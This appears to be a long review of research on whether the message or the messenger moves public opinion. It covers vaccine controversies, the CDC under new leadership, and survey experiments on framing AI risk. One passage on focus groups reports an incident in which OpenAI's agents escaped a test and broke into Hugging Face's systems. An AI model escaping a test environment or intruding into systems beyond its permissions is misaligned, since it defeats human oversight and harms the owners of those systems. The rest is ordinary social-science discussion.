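Suppose two women each think there is a 50% chance that a vaccine causes serious harm. One expert tells them that it does, and another tells them that it doesn't. Anna thinks the first expert is right 80% of the time and the second 60%. Her odds of harm become (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6), or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. Beth swaps the two percentages and ends up at 27%. They disagree because they already held different beliefs about the experts, not because either bent the evidence to suit her friends.

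Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that most experiments on politically motivated reasoning can't separate motive from prior belief, because people's politics are correlated with both. The HPV experiment has this problem too. Readers might reasonably use a book about American manhood to guess whether its author would slant the evidence or what he would count as a harm, even though it seems a poor reason to believe him about side effects because it doesn't show what he knows about virology.

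If people distrust an expert because of what they believe about the expert's record, a better record should eventually change their minds. But it will do little if they are protecting their place in a group, until agreeing with the expert no longer looks disloyal.

### Merck's campaign for school mandates

The real vaccine was politically controversial while Kahan's group was running its experiment. American regulators had approved the drug company Merck's vaccine, Gardasil, in June 2006. CTV News' *Merck suspends lobbying for vaccine* reports sales of $235 million by the end of that year. Merck then lobbied for laws requiring girls to have the vaccine to attend school. Its campaign reached more than 20 states, according to The Washington Times (2007), and some of the money went through Women in Government, an organisation of female state legislators.

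In February 2007 Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, issued the first state order requiring the HPV vaccine. Perry was a conservative Republican, so other conservatives could have taken this as a sign that the vaccine was acceptable. Then it emerged that Merck had contributed to his re-election campaign. The Texas legislature passed a bill overturning the order, and Perry did not veto it.

A Republican legislator in Virginia opposed the bill to require the vaccine, though he had no objection to the vaccine itself. He told The Washington Times that "there was a red flag right there" because a drug company had brought the bill forward. Merck suspended its lobbying that month, and its medical director for vaccines said the company's role had become a distraction from preventing cancer.

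Kahan and Landrum (2017) argue that the manufacturer's decisions probably caused much of the conflict by turning a medical question into a contest between cultural groups. The argument draws on a comparison with the hepatitis B vaccine that Kahan had made in *Science* in 2013. Like HPV, hepatitis B spreads through sex, but American health authorities had added the vaccine to the childhood schedule in the 1990s with little political conflict. Most parents heard about that vaccine from their child's doctor, while many first heard about Gardasil from news reports of a fight over schoolgirls, sex and government orders. The Cultural Cognition Project's *HPV Vaccine* says that the controversy was foreseeable and that people foresaw it.

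The comparison is persuasive but imperfect, because parents have less reason to think about sex when considering the hepatitis B vaccine. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, and doctors give the vaccine to newborns. Sarah Gollust and colleagues provided some experimental support in 2010, when they found that reading about the controversy made people less supportive of state requirements for the HPV vaccine.

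The trust view explains the reaction to Merck at least as well. A Republican legislator, not an obvious opponent of business, objected to the sponsor's motive. Sonfield's *Merck Backs Off Campaign to Make Cervical Cancer Vaccination School Entry Requirement* lists mainstream public health organisations among the critics of the mandates, along with vaccine sceptics and conservatives who wanted schools to promote abstinence. Distrust of the industry was also widespread. *How Did We Get Here* cites a 2007 poll in which about 70% of Americans agreed that drug companies put profits ahead of people.

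Identity and trust probably worked together in Texas. Perry's endorsement helped somewhat as long as conservatives thought it was his own opinion, and stopped helping when they learned about the money. The damage to mandates lasted, and *A comprehensive review of HPV vaccination policies in the United States* lists only Virginia, Rhode Island, Hawaii and the District of Columbia as requiring the vaccine for school entry.

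### Endorsers and the COVID-19 vaccines

By October 2021, 91% of Democrats had taken a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 62% of Republicans. *Partisan differences in healthcare decision-making* reports that party predicts COVID-19 vaccination better than education, race or health insurance does. Yet the vaccines came from Operation Warp Speed, a Trump administration programme.

*The role of non–COVID-specific and COVID-specific factors in predicting a shift in* recounts that in 2020, before there was a vaccine, prominent Democrats suggested that Trump might sacrifice safety to announce one before the November election. Gallup found that the share of Democrats willing to take a vaccine rose from 53% in late September to 69% in a poll that ended just before the election, while Republicans stayed at 49%. Between the two polls, regulators set safety requirements that made approval before the election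 practically impossible. Democrats may have been following their leaders, but they also had a new reason to think that nobody would rush the vaccine.

Kreps, Prasad and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, measured how much endorsers mattered compared with the vaccine itself. In July 2020 they showed 1,971 adults five pairs of imaginary vaccines and asked them to choose one or neither from each pair. They randomly varied seven features, including effectiveness, side effects, country of origin and endorser. Researchers can then estimate the effect of a feature by comparing, for example, how often people chose vaccines with 90% effectiveness and vaccines with 50%, because the other features should average out.

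| Change in the vaccine | Change in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| 90% effective instead of 50% | +16 points |
| Severe side effects in 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 | +7 points |
| Protection for five years instead of one | +5 points |
| Emergency authorisation instead of full approval | −3 points |
| From China instead of the United States | −13 points |
| Endorsed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) instead of Trump | +9 points |
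| Endorsed by the World Health Organization instead of Trump | +6 points |
| Endorsed by Joe Biden instead of Trump | +2 points, not distinguishable from zero |

Effectiveness mattered most, as expected under the hazard view. But replacing Trump with the CDC affected choices slightly more than a hundredfold cut in the risk of hospitalisation or death, and a Chinese origin lowered the vaccine's appeal almost as much as the drop in effectiveness did. The size of each effect depends on the range of values the researchers chose. Including a vaccine that was 10% effective would presumably have made effectiveness look even more important.

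These figures are averages over everyone, so they are a poor guide to the effects of group identity. If an endorsement from Trump attracts Republicans and repels Democrats, the two effects can cancel out. Kreps and colleagues recommended relying on health experts rather than politicians, which makes sense for a message to the whole country but may be wrong for a message to people who already distrust health experts.

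In 2021, Sophia Pink, James Chu and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans. Some saw Republican politicians endorse the vaccine, some saw Democratic politicians endorse it, and others saw neutral material. Stated intentions to get vaccinated were 7.0% higher among people who saw the Republican endorsements than among those who saw the Democratic ones, and 5.7% higher than among those who saw the neutral material. People who saw the Democratic endorsements were also less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated.

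This is a clear effect of party cues, though not a large one, and saying you will get a vaccine is easier than getting it. However, *Assessing the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccine lotteries* cites work in which endorsements by Trump and the World Health Organization failed to change Republicans' intentions to get vaccinated. Cues may work better when they match what supporters are inclined to think. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts* describes an experiment with 316 people in which Trump's old tweets against vaccines made his supporters more hesitant.

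### Trump's endorsement in 1,083 counties

In *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023) spent almost $100,000 on YouTube advertisements to test whether a party cue could change behaviour. Their 27-second video used clips from Fox stations, including one in which Trump recommended the vaccine. Their survey of unvaccinated Republicans in August and September 2021 supported the choice of Trump, since 40% had a great deal of confidence in his advice about the vaccine, compared with 23% for their own doctor and 11% for the scientific community.

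The researchers selected 2,168 counties where no more than half the population was fully vaccinated. They randomly assigned 1,083 to receive the advertisements in the second half of October 2021 and left 1,085 as a comparison group. About six million people saw the video. The researchers then used official records to compare how first doses changed in the two groups.

The advertisements appeared to add 103 first doses in the average treated county, or about 104,000 in total, at roughly a dollar per dose. That would be far cheaper than the cash payment of $24 per extra vaccination in Sweden, one of the comparisons Larsen and colleagues give.

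But the estimate is very uncertain. If the advertisements did nothing, the probability of an increase at least this large was 9.7% on a one-tailed test, which ignores the possibility that they put people off. A conventional 95% range runs from about 52 fewer doses per county to 257 more. When the researchers gave larger counties more weight, the effect on the vaccination rate was no longer significant even by their lenient standard. They also added an adjustment for population that was not in their original plan. An extra 103 people is about 0.2% of the average treated county, so even a real effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

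The trial also didn't include a second advertisement, such as one with a doctor. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that they may just have made a good advertisement.

The effect was larger in counties where Trump's share of the vote was below the median of 69.4%. A simple theory of party cues doesn't easily explain this, because his endorsement should presumably count most where he has the most supporters. A few months after leaving office, Trump recommended a vaccine that his own government had paid for. But when he endorsed vaccination at events that autumn, some of his strongest supporters booed. By then, refusing the vaccine had become a sign of belonging for many of them. This fits the idea that a leader can steer a group more easily before it settles on a position, and that afterwards the group can ignore its leader.

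### Gain and loss wording

If the messenger's identity matters this much, wording might matter even more, since a health department can change its leaflet more easily than its reputation. Vaccines offer a good test of one kind of wording. A gain-framed message describes the benefits of vaccination, such as protection from disease, and a loss-framed message describes the risks of not being vaccinated.

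*The relative persuasiveness of gain- and loss-framed messages for promoting vaccination* (O'Keefe and Nan, 2012) combined 32 studies with 11,814 participants and found no significant difference between the two kinds of message. Neither the type of vaccine nor the exact phrasing of the outcomes changed this result, though there was a hint that loss-framed messages worked better on parents deciding for their children. *Effects of Message Framing on Human Papillomavirus Vaccination*, a later review of 19 studies, also found no clear effect on attitudes or intentions.

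This is very different from the reversal in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, but their participants were choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble. Someone reading a vaccine leaflet is usually deciding only whether to get vaccinated, and "it protects you" and "without it you are at risk" give much the same reason to do so.

The finding provides little evidence about emphasis framing. Amy Leader and colleagues found in 2009 that women were more inclined to get the HPV vaccine after reading only that it prevented cervical cancer than after reading that it also prevented a sexually transmitted infection. Choosing between those descriptions also means choosing which values to bring into the discussion.

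*Communication Strategies to Promote COVID-19 Vaccination Intention* (2025) reviewed 61 studies and found that a message's source influenced people's intention to get vaccinated more consistently than its framing did. Experts and general practitioners were the most effective sources. The effects of framing also varied with political identity, so wording that helps with one audience may have no effect on another.

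### The CDC under new leadership

The clearest recent case of an institution coming under new control began in February 2025, when Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became US health secretary. That June he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. In August the White House fired the CDC's director. In January 2026 the CDC announced that it would recommend fewer vaccines for all children.

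The health research organisation KFF has asked Americans how much they trust the CDC to provide reliable information about vaccines. The share who trusted it a great deal or a fair amount fell from 63% in September 2023, under President Biden, to 47% in January 2026. Among Democrats, it fell from 64% to 55% in the last four months of that period. Among Republicans, it was 43% in January 2026, 12 points lower than among Democrats. Under Biden, the gap between the parties had at times exceeded 40 points.

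Much of the partisan gap in confidence in the agency disappeared when the other party took charge, as the identity view predicts. But the agency also replaced its expert advisers and changed its advice, which could have lowered Democrats' confidence regardless of party loyalty. To isolate the effect of party, pollsters would need to ask about advice that stayed the same under both administrations.

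Overall trust fell by 16 points. If people simply trusted whatever their own side ran, Republican trust should have risen about as much as Democratic trust fell, leaving the overall figure roughly level. Kennedy, the new health secretary, was a Democrat until 2023, so some Republicans may not have seen him as one of their own. Others had come to distrust the CDC during the pandemic, and Kennedy, who had spent years attacking its vaccine advice, gave them little reason to start trusting it.

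## Whether the message or the messenger moves opinion more on AI

The CDC changed its leaders and its advice within a year, so polls can't show which change reduced trust in the agency more. An experiment can separate the two effects by giving people the same message from different messengers. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did this for AI in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Most experiments on AI vary only the message, but theirs varied both the message and the messenger. Their messages were about energy use rather than catastrophe.

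They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the answers of 2,142. A control group read nothing. The others read one of two paragraphs:

- The positive paragraph said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by far more alongside efficiency policies and low-carbon power.
- The negative paragraph said that building AI into every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does.

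Each paragraph had two versions with the same figures, one citing a scientist's work and the other a news article. Participants then answered on scales from −100 to +100. The results are differences from the control group.

| Question | After the positive paragraph | After the negative paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Will AI be good for humanity? | +1.8, not distinguishable from zero | −10.5 |
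| Should AI companies face stricter environmental regulation? | −4.2, not distinguishable from zero | +5.4 |
| Should the government subsidise AI-controlled heating and cooling? | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The messenger hardly affected what people believed about the environment. The positive paragraph raised their expectations by 20.4 points when it came from a scientific source and 20.7 when it came from a news source, and the negative one lowered them by 28.4 and 30.4 points respectively. Switching paragraphs therefore changed expectations by about 50 points, while switching messengers changed them by at most 2.

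The result is lopsided, but the survey question favoured the message. People were asked whether AI would be good for the environment just after reading that it might use as much electricity as a whole country. Much of the shift may have come from people sensibly repeating what they had learned.

Support for regulation is a better guide to public tolerance, and on that measure the effects of message and messenger are much closer in size. The negative paragraph raised support by 7.6 points when it came from a scientist. The average across both sources was 5.4 points, so it must have raised support by only about 3 points when it came from a news source. The positive paragraph lowered support by 6.0 points with a news source, which implies a drop of about 2.5 points with a scientist. Changing the messenger therefore shifted support by roughly 4 points, nearly as much as the paragraphs themselves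 did.

None of those differences between messengers is statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to detect them. Brodeur and colleagues planned for groups of about 400, enough to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Judging by the significance levels they report, the negative paragraph moved support for regulation by only about a ninth of a standard deviation. A messenger effect of that size would probably have gone undetected. The experiment is therefore solid evidence that the messenger made no difference to beliefs, but only weak evidence that this was also true of policy views.

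The table also shows people drawing broad conclusions from narrow facts. Learning about electricity use made them more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, and reading a paragraph about buildings made them more willing to pay for a chatbot. This resembles the affect heuristic. People may also treat "AI" as one thing, in which case a campaign about data centres could change their tolerance of quite different risks.

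Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council funded the work. It is a public body with no obvious stake in the answer.

### Why a scientist and a journalist make a weak test

This experiment compared two fairly neutral messengers, a scientist who estimates AI's electricity use and a reporter who writes up the estimate. Neither is a sponsor or profits from selling AI. The experiment therefore can't test the trust view's prediction of a large difference when only one source has something to gain, for example when a developer and an independent laboratory both call a model safe.

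The two versions also differed by only a few words, and the news articles reported scientists' findings, so readers could reasonably have found both versions equally credible.

A party sponsor's effects on Democrats and Republicans can cancel out, as with the vaccine endorsements, so a proper test would report results for each party's supporters separately. Brodeur and colleagues asked people beforehand how much they trusted scientists and the news media, but used the answers to adjust their estimates. They suggest that later research examine how framing interacts with trust in technology companies or governments.

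The label "scientist" is less neutral for AI than for most subjects. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) reports that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI science is causing unintended consequences. Political ideology predicted views of AI science much less well than views of climate science. This suggests that cultural identity had not yet shaped opinion on AI as it had on the climate, and that a party's endorsement might still have a large effect.

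Some experiments mix the message with the messenger. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found in two experiments that telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for AI with social benefits. A consensus message is both an argument and an endorsement, so the increase can't be attributed to either one alone. In Germany, *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* treated AI itself as a possible messenger by having people either read an article about AI or talk to a chatbot. It varied whether the AI was presented with human-like or machine-like cues, which is different from varying who sponsors it.

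A Chinese experiment from April 2026 comes closer to testing sponsors. Zhang (2026) reports in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* that 635 adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The post described either a visible or an invisible risk of AI and came from one of six sources: an AI system, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or a popular science influencer.

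Zhang put the data online that June with a description of the design but no results. The results, once published, may still reveal little about the effect of messengers. Each source had only about 106 readers, so the study could reliably detect a difference between two sources only if it was about 0.4 standard deviations or larger. The survey also measured trust in AI, fear of it and the credibility of the post, which are only indirect measures of whether people would tolerate the risk.

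### Articles, headlines and single sentences

Experiments that vary only the message are more common and larger. For one published in *Science Communication* in 2025, Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen surveyed about 3,000 Americans from a commercial online panel in May 2024. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, and another read one of similar length on its risks.

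The articles covered the same topics, which makes this a fairer comparison of hope and alarm than the one about energy. For instance, the positive article promised personal teaching for every pupil, while the negative one suggested that pupils might no longer learn to write. On seven-point scales, the negative article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and the positive one raised it by 0.24. The negative article also made people think federal regulation was more important, by 0.21 points, but the positive article did not make them think it was less important.

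There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The researchers report the same two figures, 0.24 and 0.67, for a separate question on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error. They also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to skip, which may be why it had 1,330 people while the other groups had 829 and 877. If people who skip articles differ from people who read them, the groups were no longer strictly comparable.

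Georgia State University paid for the survey. Neither article named a source with a stake in AI, and the researchers suggested testing the same articles with trusted and distrusted messengers.

Much shorter messages have less effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested single-sentence messages on 1,936 Americans in March 2020. One said that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and the other said that it could "spell the end of humanity". Neither group's support for AI differed detectably from the control group's, but the two groups differed from each other by 0.17 standard deviations.

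Some participants also saw pictures, which had no clear effect on their own. But support was lowest among people who saw the gloomy sentence beside murderous robots from *The Terminator* and *Avengers*, and highest among those who saw the hopeful sentence beside Siri and Alexa. These two groups differed by about half a point on a five-point scale. Another group read both sentences, and their support was close to that of people who had read neither, as in the earlier experiments on competing frames. But the effects were too small to show that the two sentences had cancelled each other out.

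The survey used a randomly recruited panel, so its sample is better than most in this field. The Charles Koch Foundation, whose founder has long opposed government regulation of business, funded the work. The researchers took full responsibility for the design, and their finding that one sentence has little effect would be of little use as propaganda for either side.

### Extinction warnings and present harms

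Critics often complain that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing, but neither Palm's group nor Bingaman's tested this. Some add that the distraction suits technology companies, because a hypothetical catastrophe is less awkward for them than biased software or deepfake pornography.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the complaint that such narratives do distract. Their three experiments involved 10,800 people, mostly Americans. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*. Each participant read five items about either existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group, which read none.

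The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result just missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and in the larger third experiment the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction.

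This is good evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract individual readers from other risks. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it leaves open whether such talk diverts research funding or regulators' attention. A survey respondent can be very worried about many risks at once, but a minister has limited time for AI legislation.

These experiments used different scales, so their shifts are easier to compare as percentages of each scale's range. For example, a rise of 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 5 is about 6% of the 4-point range.

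| Experiment and what people read | Outcome | After the hopeful version | After the alarming version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues: one sentence | Support for AI | +2%, not distinguishable from zero | −2%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen: an article | Support for developing AI | +4% | −11% |
| Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen: an article | Importance of federal regulation | No clear effect | +4% |
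| Hoes and Gilardi, third experiment: five headlines | AI's ability to cause catastrophe | Not part of this comparison | +6% on a five-point scale, +3% on a ten-point scale |
| Brodeur and colleagues: a paragraph | AI's effect on the environment | +10% | −15% |
| Brodeur and colleagues: a paragraph | Support for environmental regulation | −2%, not distinguishable from zero | +3% |

This comparison is rough because answers vary less on some scales than on others, and Hoes and Gilardi's two figures for one question show how much the answer format matters. But alarming messages generally changed people's views more than hopeful ones did, and support for regulation changed less than beliefs did.

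The effects on regulation were probably small partly because most people already favoured it. The control group in the energy experiment averaged about 42 on the scale from −100 to +100. A campaign for stricter rules may therefore gain little by persuading people that rules are a good idea, and more by getting them to care about the issue when they vote.

### The same facts in human terms

A speaker can also change the vocabulary without changing the facts. Critics have long objected to anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities to machines, because they think it makes people overestimate AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, using seven- or eight-page packets drawn from real news articles, press releases and white papers. In one version, people read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think",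 and in the other, that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

In the comparison, 718 Americans answered questions before and after reading. Topics included who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. On 12 of 13 outcomes, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the two versions.

This change of wording is close to equivalence framing. For AI, it seems to have very little effect in a single sitting, though the reversal in the disease problem might lead a campaigner to expect a lot from it. Hou and colleagues accept that years of hearing that machines think could have an effect that 40 minutes of reading does not. Their funding came from the American and South Korean governments.

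FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a larger programme with 8,255 participants, 7,867 of them in three survey experiments. The institute is a non-profit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social problems. Its messages, for example, compared AI to an amplifier that makes society's biases louder or presented fair AI as a shared responsibility. Participants then answered questions about bias, policy and whether society could solve the problem.

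The experiments ran between July 2022 and March 2023, so some took place before the release of ChatGPT and all before most of the public argument about frontier AI. They also compared many messages at once. The second experiment split 2,931 people among 12 messages and a control group, or about 225 per group if the groups were equal. That is too few to reliably detect effects as small as those on regulation in the table above. Several messages called for stricter rules just before the survey asked about such rules, so some participants may have been agreeing with what they had just read.

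In *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit based on this research, the FrameWorks Institute advises communicators to move away from fear and hype and begin by explaining how AI works. The survey experiments tested only messages about bias and how AI works, so the institute did not compare an explanation with a warning of catastrophe. Its advice may still be good for someone campaigning against biased software. The institute also has a position of its own, since it describes its recommendations as a way to reduce bias, empower marginalised communities and serve the public good.

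### Whether warnings of extinction fail

The most direct advice against talking about extinction comes from people who are worried about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to mobilise the public and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. The authors work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to make the public care more about AI risks. They want strong regulation and are looking for the message most likely to produce it.

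An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked highest, those about children did nearly as well, and those about existential risk ranked last.

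This technique, known as best-worst scaling or MaxDiff, is good at ranking. People can't call every message important, as they can on a rating scale, and choosing two out of four is easier than putting 18 in order. But the technique doesn't measure whether a message changed anybody's mind. Suppose that in one town a message about jobs raises support for regulation by 12 points and a message about extinction raises it by 10. In another town, the jobs message raises support by 2 points and the extinction message has no effect. If people can tell which message is more persuasive, the two towns will produce identical rankings, even though the extinction message is worth using only in the first.

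The scores also only compare the messages with each other. A typical score is the number of times people picked a message as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst. Each question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the scores across all messages add up to zero. Some messages must therefore score below zero even if all of them are persuasive, and one must rank first even if none are. The test had no control group, and people's guesses about what would make them sign a petition are a poor measure of whether they would sign.

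The results are also less uniform than the summary suggests. Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the lowest theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, so a theme's score can depend heavily on the three sentences chosen for it. In their focus groups, people worried about jobs but rarely saw the problem as political, and many thought it was up to them to retrain, so a theme can rank first and still be a poor way to get people to lobby a legislator.

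Messages about AI risk did shift opinion in experiments that measured change. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction raised concern about catastrophe. Hou and colleagues gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from published warnings about severe risks. Afterwards, the participants viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing.

Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if there was an effect than if there was none. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 (overwhelming evidence) for the effect on society and 37 (strong evidence) for safety testing. However, the safety testing questions asked before the reading differed from those asked after it, and everyone got them in the same order, so part of that change may come from the questions. The evidence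 was inconclusive for loss of control, arguably the main subject of such warnings.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about Soares's own book. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Among 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming AI development goes largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

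People who already knew more about the subject raised their estimates less. The 15 who had heard only a little about it raised theirs by 12 points on average, and the 32 who knew a great deal raised theirs by 3. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This fits the idea that first impressions matter most, but the audience had chosen to attend a talk on extinction, there was no control group, and half of those present did not complete both surveys. Some may also have raised their estimates out of politeness after listening to the speaker for an hour.

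A warning of extinction can make people more worried about AI and still rank below a warning about jobs when people have to choose between the two. The ranking is probably the better guide for someone buying a single advertisement to catch people's attention, but it is poor evidence that the public can't take in a catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the extinction warning's low ranking to people's avoidance of thoughts about death and their weak grasp of exponential growth, though they acknowledge that they have no experimental evidence of either mechanism for AI.

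### Company leaders or a real incident

When the heads of AI companies warn about AI risk, they are warning about their own products. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants in July heard that they should take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies that develop frontier AI, did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

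For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of a real incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like conjecture in July seemed plausible to them.

The results fit the hazard view's prediction that events move opinion more than endorsements do, but they don't establish it. These were focus groups, so participants talked to one another and don't represent all conservatives or all liberals. The July and August groups met weeks apart, while AI news was changing quickly. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber, adding a claim that AI is dehumanising and acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could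 have helped.

The difference between liberals and conservatives in July has several possible explanations. Conservatives may distrust the three men, or they may distrust the idea of catastrophic AI regardless of who describes it. They may also suspect that a company leader who calls his product dangerous is boasting about its power. A group that heard the same warning without a named source would have helped distinguish these explanations.

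The published summary does not give the number of participants or name a client. It recommends a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", so the purpose was evidently to find wording for a campaign. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which participants found weak, but a firm looking for the best case for regulation may not have written the strongest opposing script.

Consistent with the experiments, participants in the July groups supported six specific measures, including government testing and a duty to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but were more receptive to particular rules. If this holds in the wider population, support for oversight may depend less on whether people believe AI could cause extinction than campaigners or companies suppose.

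Engagious and Trippenbach's group give conflicting advice. Trippenbach's group recommends building a movement on everyday harms and letting the resulting rules cover the catastrophic risks. Engagious also recommends starting with everyday harms, but then using a real incident to make catastrophe believable. Nobody has tested the two strategies against each other.

### The comparisons still missing

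In the one published experiment that measured both well, the message clearly changed beliefs about AI more than the messenger did. But that experiment used only two messengers, both neutral, and did not cover frontier risks. Almost no research has tested whether the result would differ if the messenger were a company, a government, a political party or a campaign group.

A suitable experiment would give people the same statement about losing control of a frontier system, attributed at random to one of these sponsors or to nobody. It would need to test both a warning and a reassurance. A developer has an obvious motive to say its model is safe, but if it admits to a danger, it might be unusually credible or might seem to be promoting its product. Averaging the results for the two messages would hide both effects. The researchers would also have to report results for Republicans and Democrats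 separately and ask participants what they thought the sponsor stood to gain.

A study should also test opposing sponsors, because in public debate people hear a developer's reassurance and a campaigner's warning in the same week. Only Bingaman and colleagues gave some participants both sides, in two short sentences without named sources. The questions should cover support for particular rules and the importance of AI compared with other issues. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition among their measures, which is closer to behaviour than a stated opinion. A second survey some weeks later would show whether any effects lasted.

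The cost may explain why nobody has run this experiment. If changing the sponsor moves support for regulation by about as much as the energy paragraphs did, each group needs roughly 1,200 people for a good chance of detecting the difference. Testing four sponsors and an unnamed source, each with a warning and a reassurance, would take ten groups, or 12,000 people. Testing whether the effect differs between the parties would take several times as many.

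## Who stands behind AI and who pays for messages about it

Nobody has yet compared a company's warning about frontier AI with a campaign group's, but polls give some idea of each sponsor's existing reputation. The companies' reputation is poor. In February 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. The overall figure was the same in 2024, but since then it had fallen from 60% to 53% among Republicans and risen from 59% to 65% among Democrats. This shift is roughly consistent with the identity view, since a Republican government had taken the industry's side, though more than half of Republicans still doubted the companies.

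Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier but higher than in 2023 and 2024. The question covered all businesses, so some respondents may have been thinking of companies such as their bank rather than AI firms. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons also have a negative opinion of AI firms, although tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

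The people who run the companies are no more trusted. Most American voters don't trust them to make decisions in society's best interests, according to Johnson's *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (2026). A poll for CNBC asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine of the industry's leaders (Euronews, 2026). The respondents were aged 18 to 34, and 26% trusted Google's Sundar Pichai while 24% trusted Anthropic's Dario Amodei (TechSpot, *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least*, 2026). Amodei has warned about AI much more loudly than Pichai, but this doesn't seem to have made much difference to how many people trust him. However, many people under 35 may not know who either man is.

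AI scientists also have a poorer reputation than other scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked a national panel about scientists' credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct themselves and benefit to society. These ratings and political ideology explained less of people's support for federal funding of AI science than of climate science or science in general. This fits poorly with the trust view, under which opinions of the scientists should matter a lot. However, supporting research funding differs from accepting the risks of a finished system.

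### Developers who warn about their own products

The heads of AI companies warn about their products voluntarily, whereas drug companies list side effects because the law requires it. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* gives several examples, including Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate a large share of office jobs. The executives may believe their warnings, but they may also be advertising how powerful their products are or asking for rules that would suit them.

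The sincere reading has some support from psychology, because people tend to believe a speaker who argues against his own interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams presented people with the opinions of a convicted criminal. He was persuasive when he argued for more powerful courts and had almost no effect when he argued for weaker ones.

It also has some support from history. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, its future chief executive Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI product to sell then. Two of the field's most eminent scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, give similar warnings, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. The warnings may also hurt AI companies, since several chief executives privately told Axios that they feared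 a movement to ban AI by the 2028 election.

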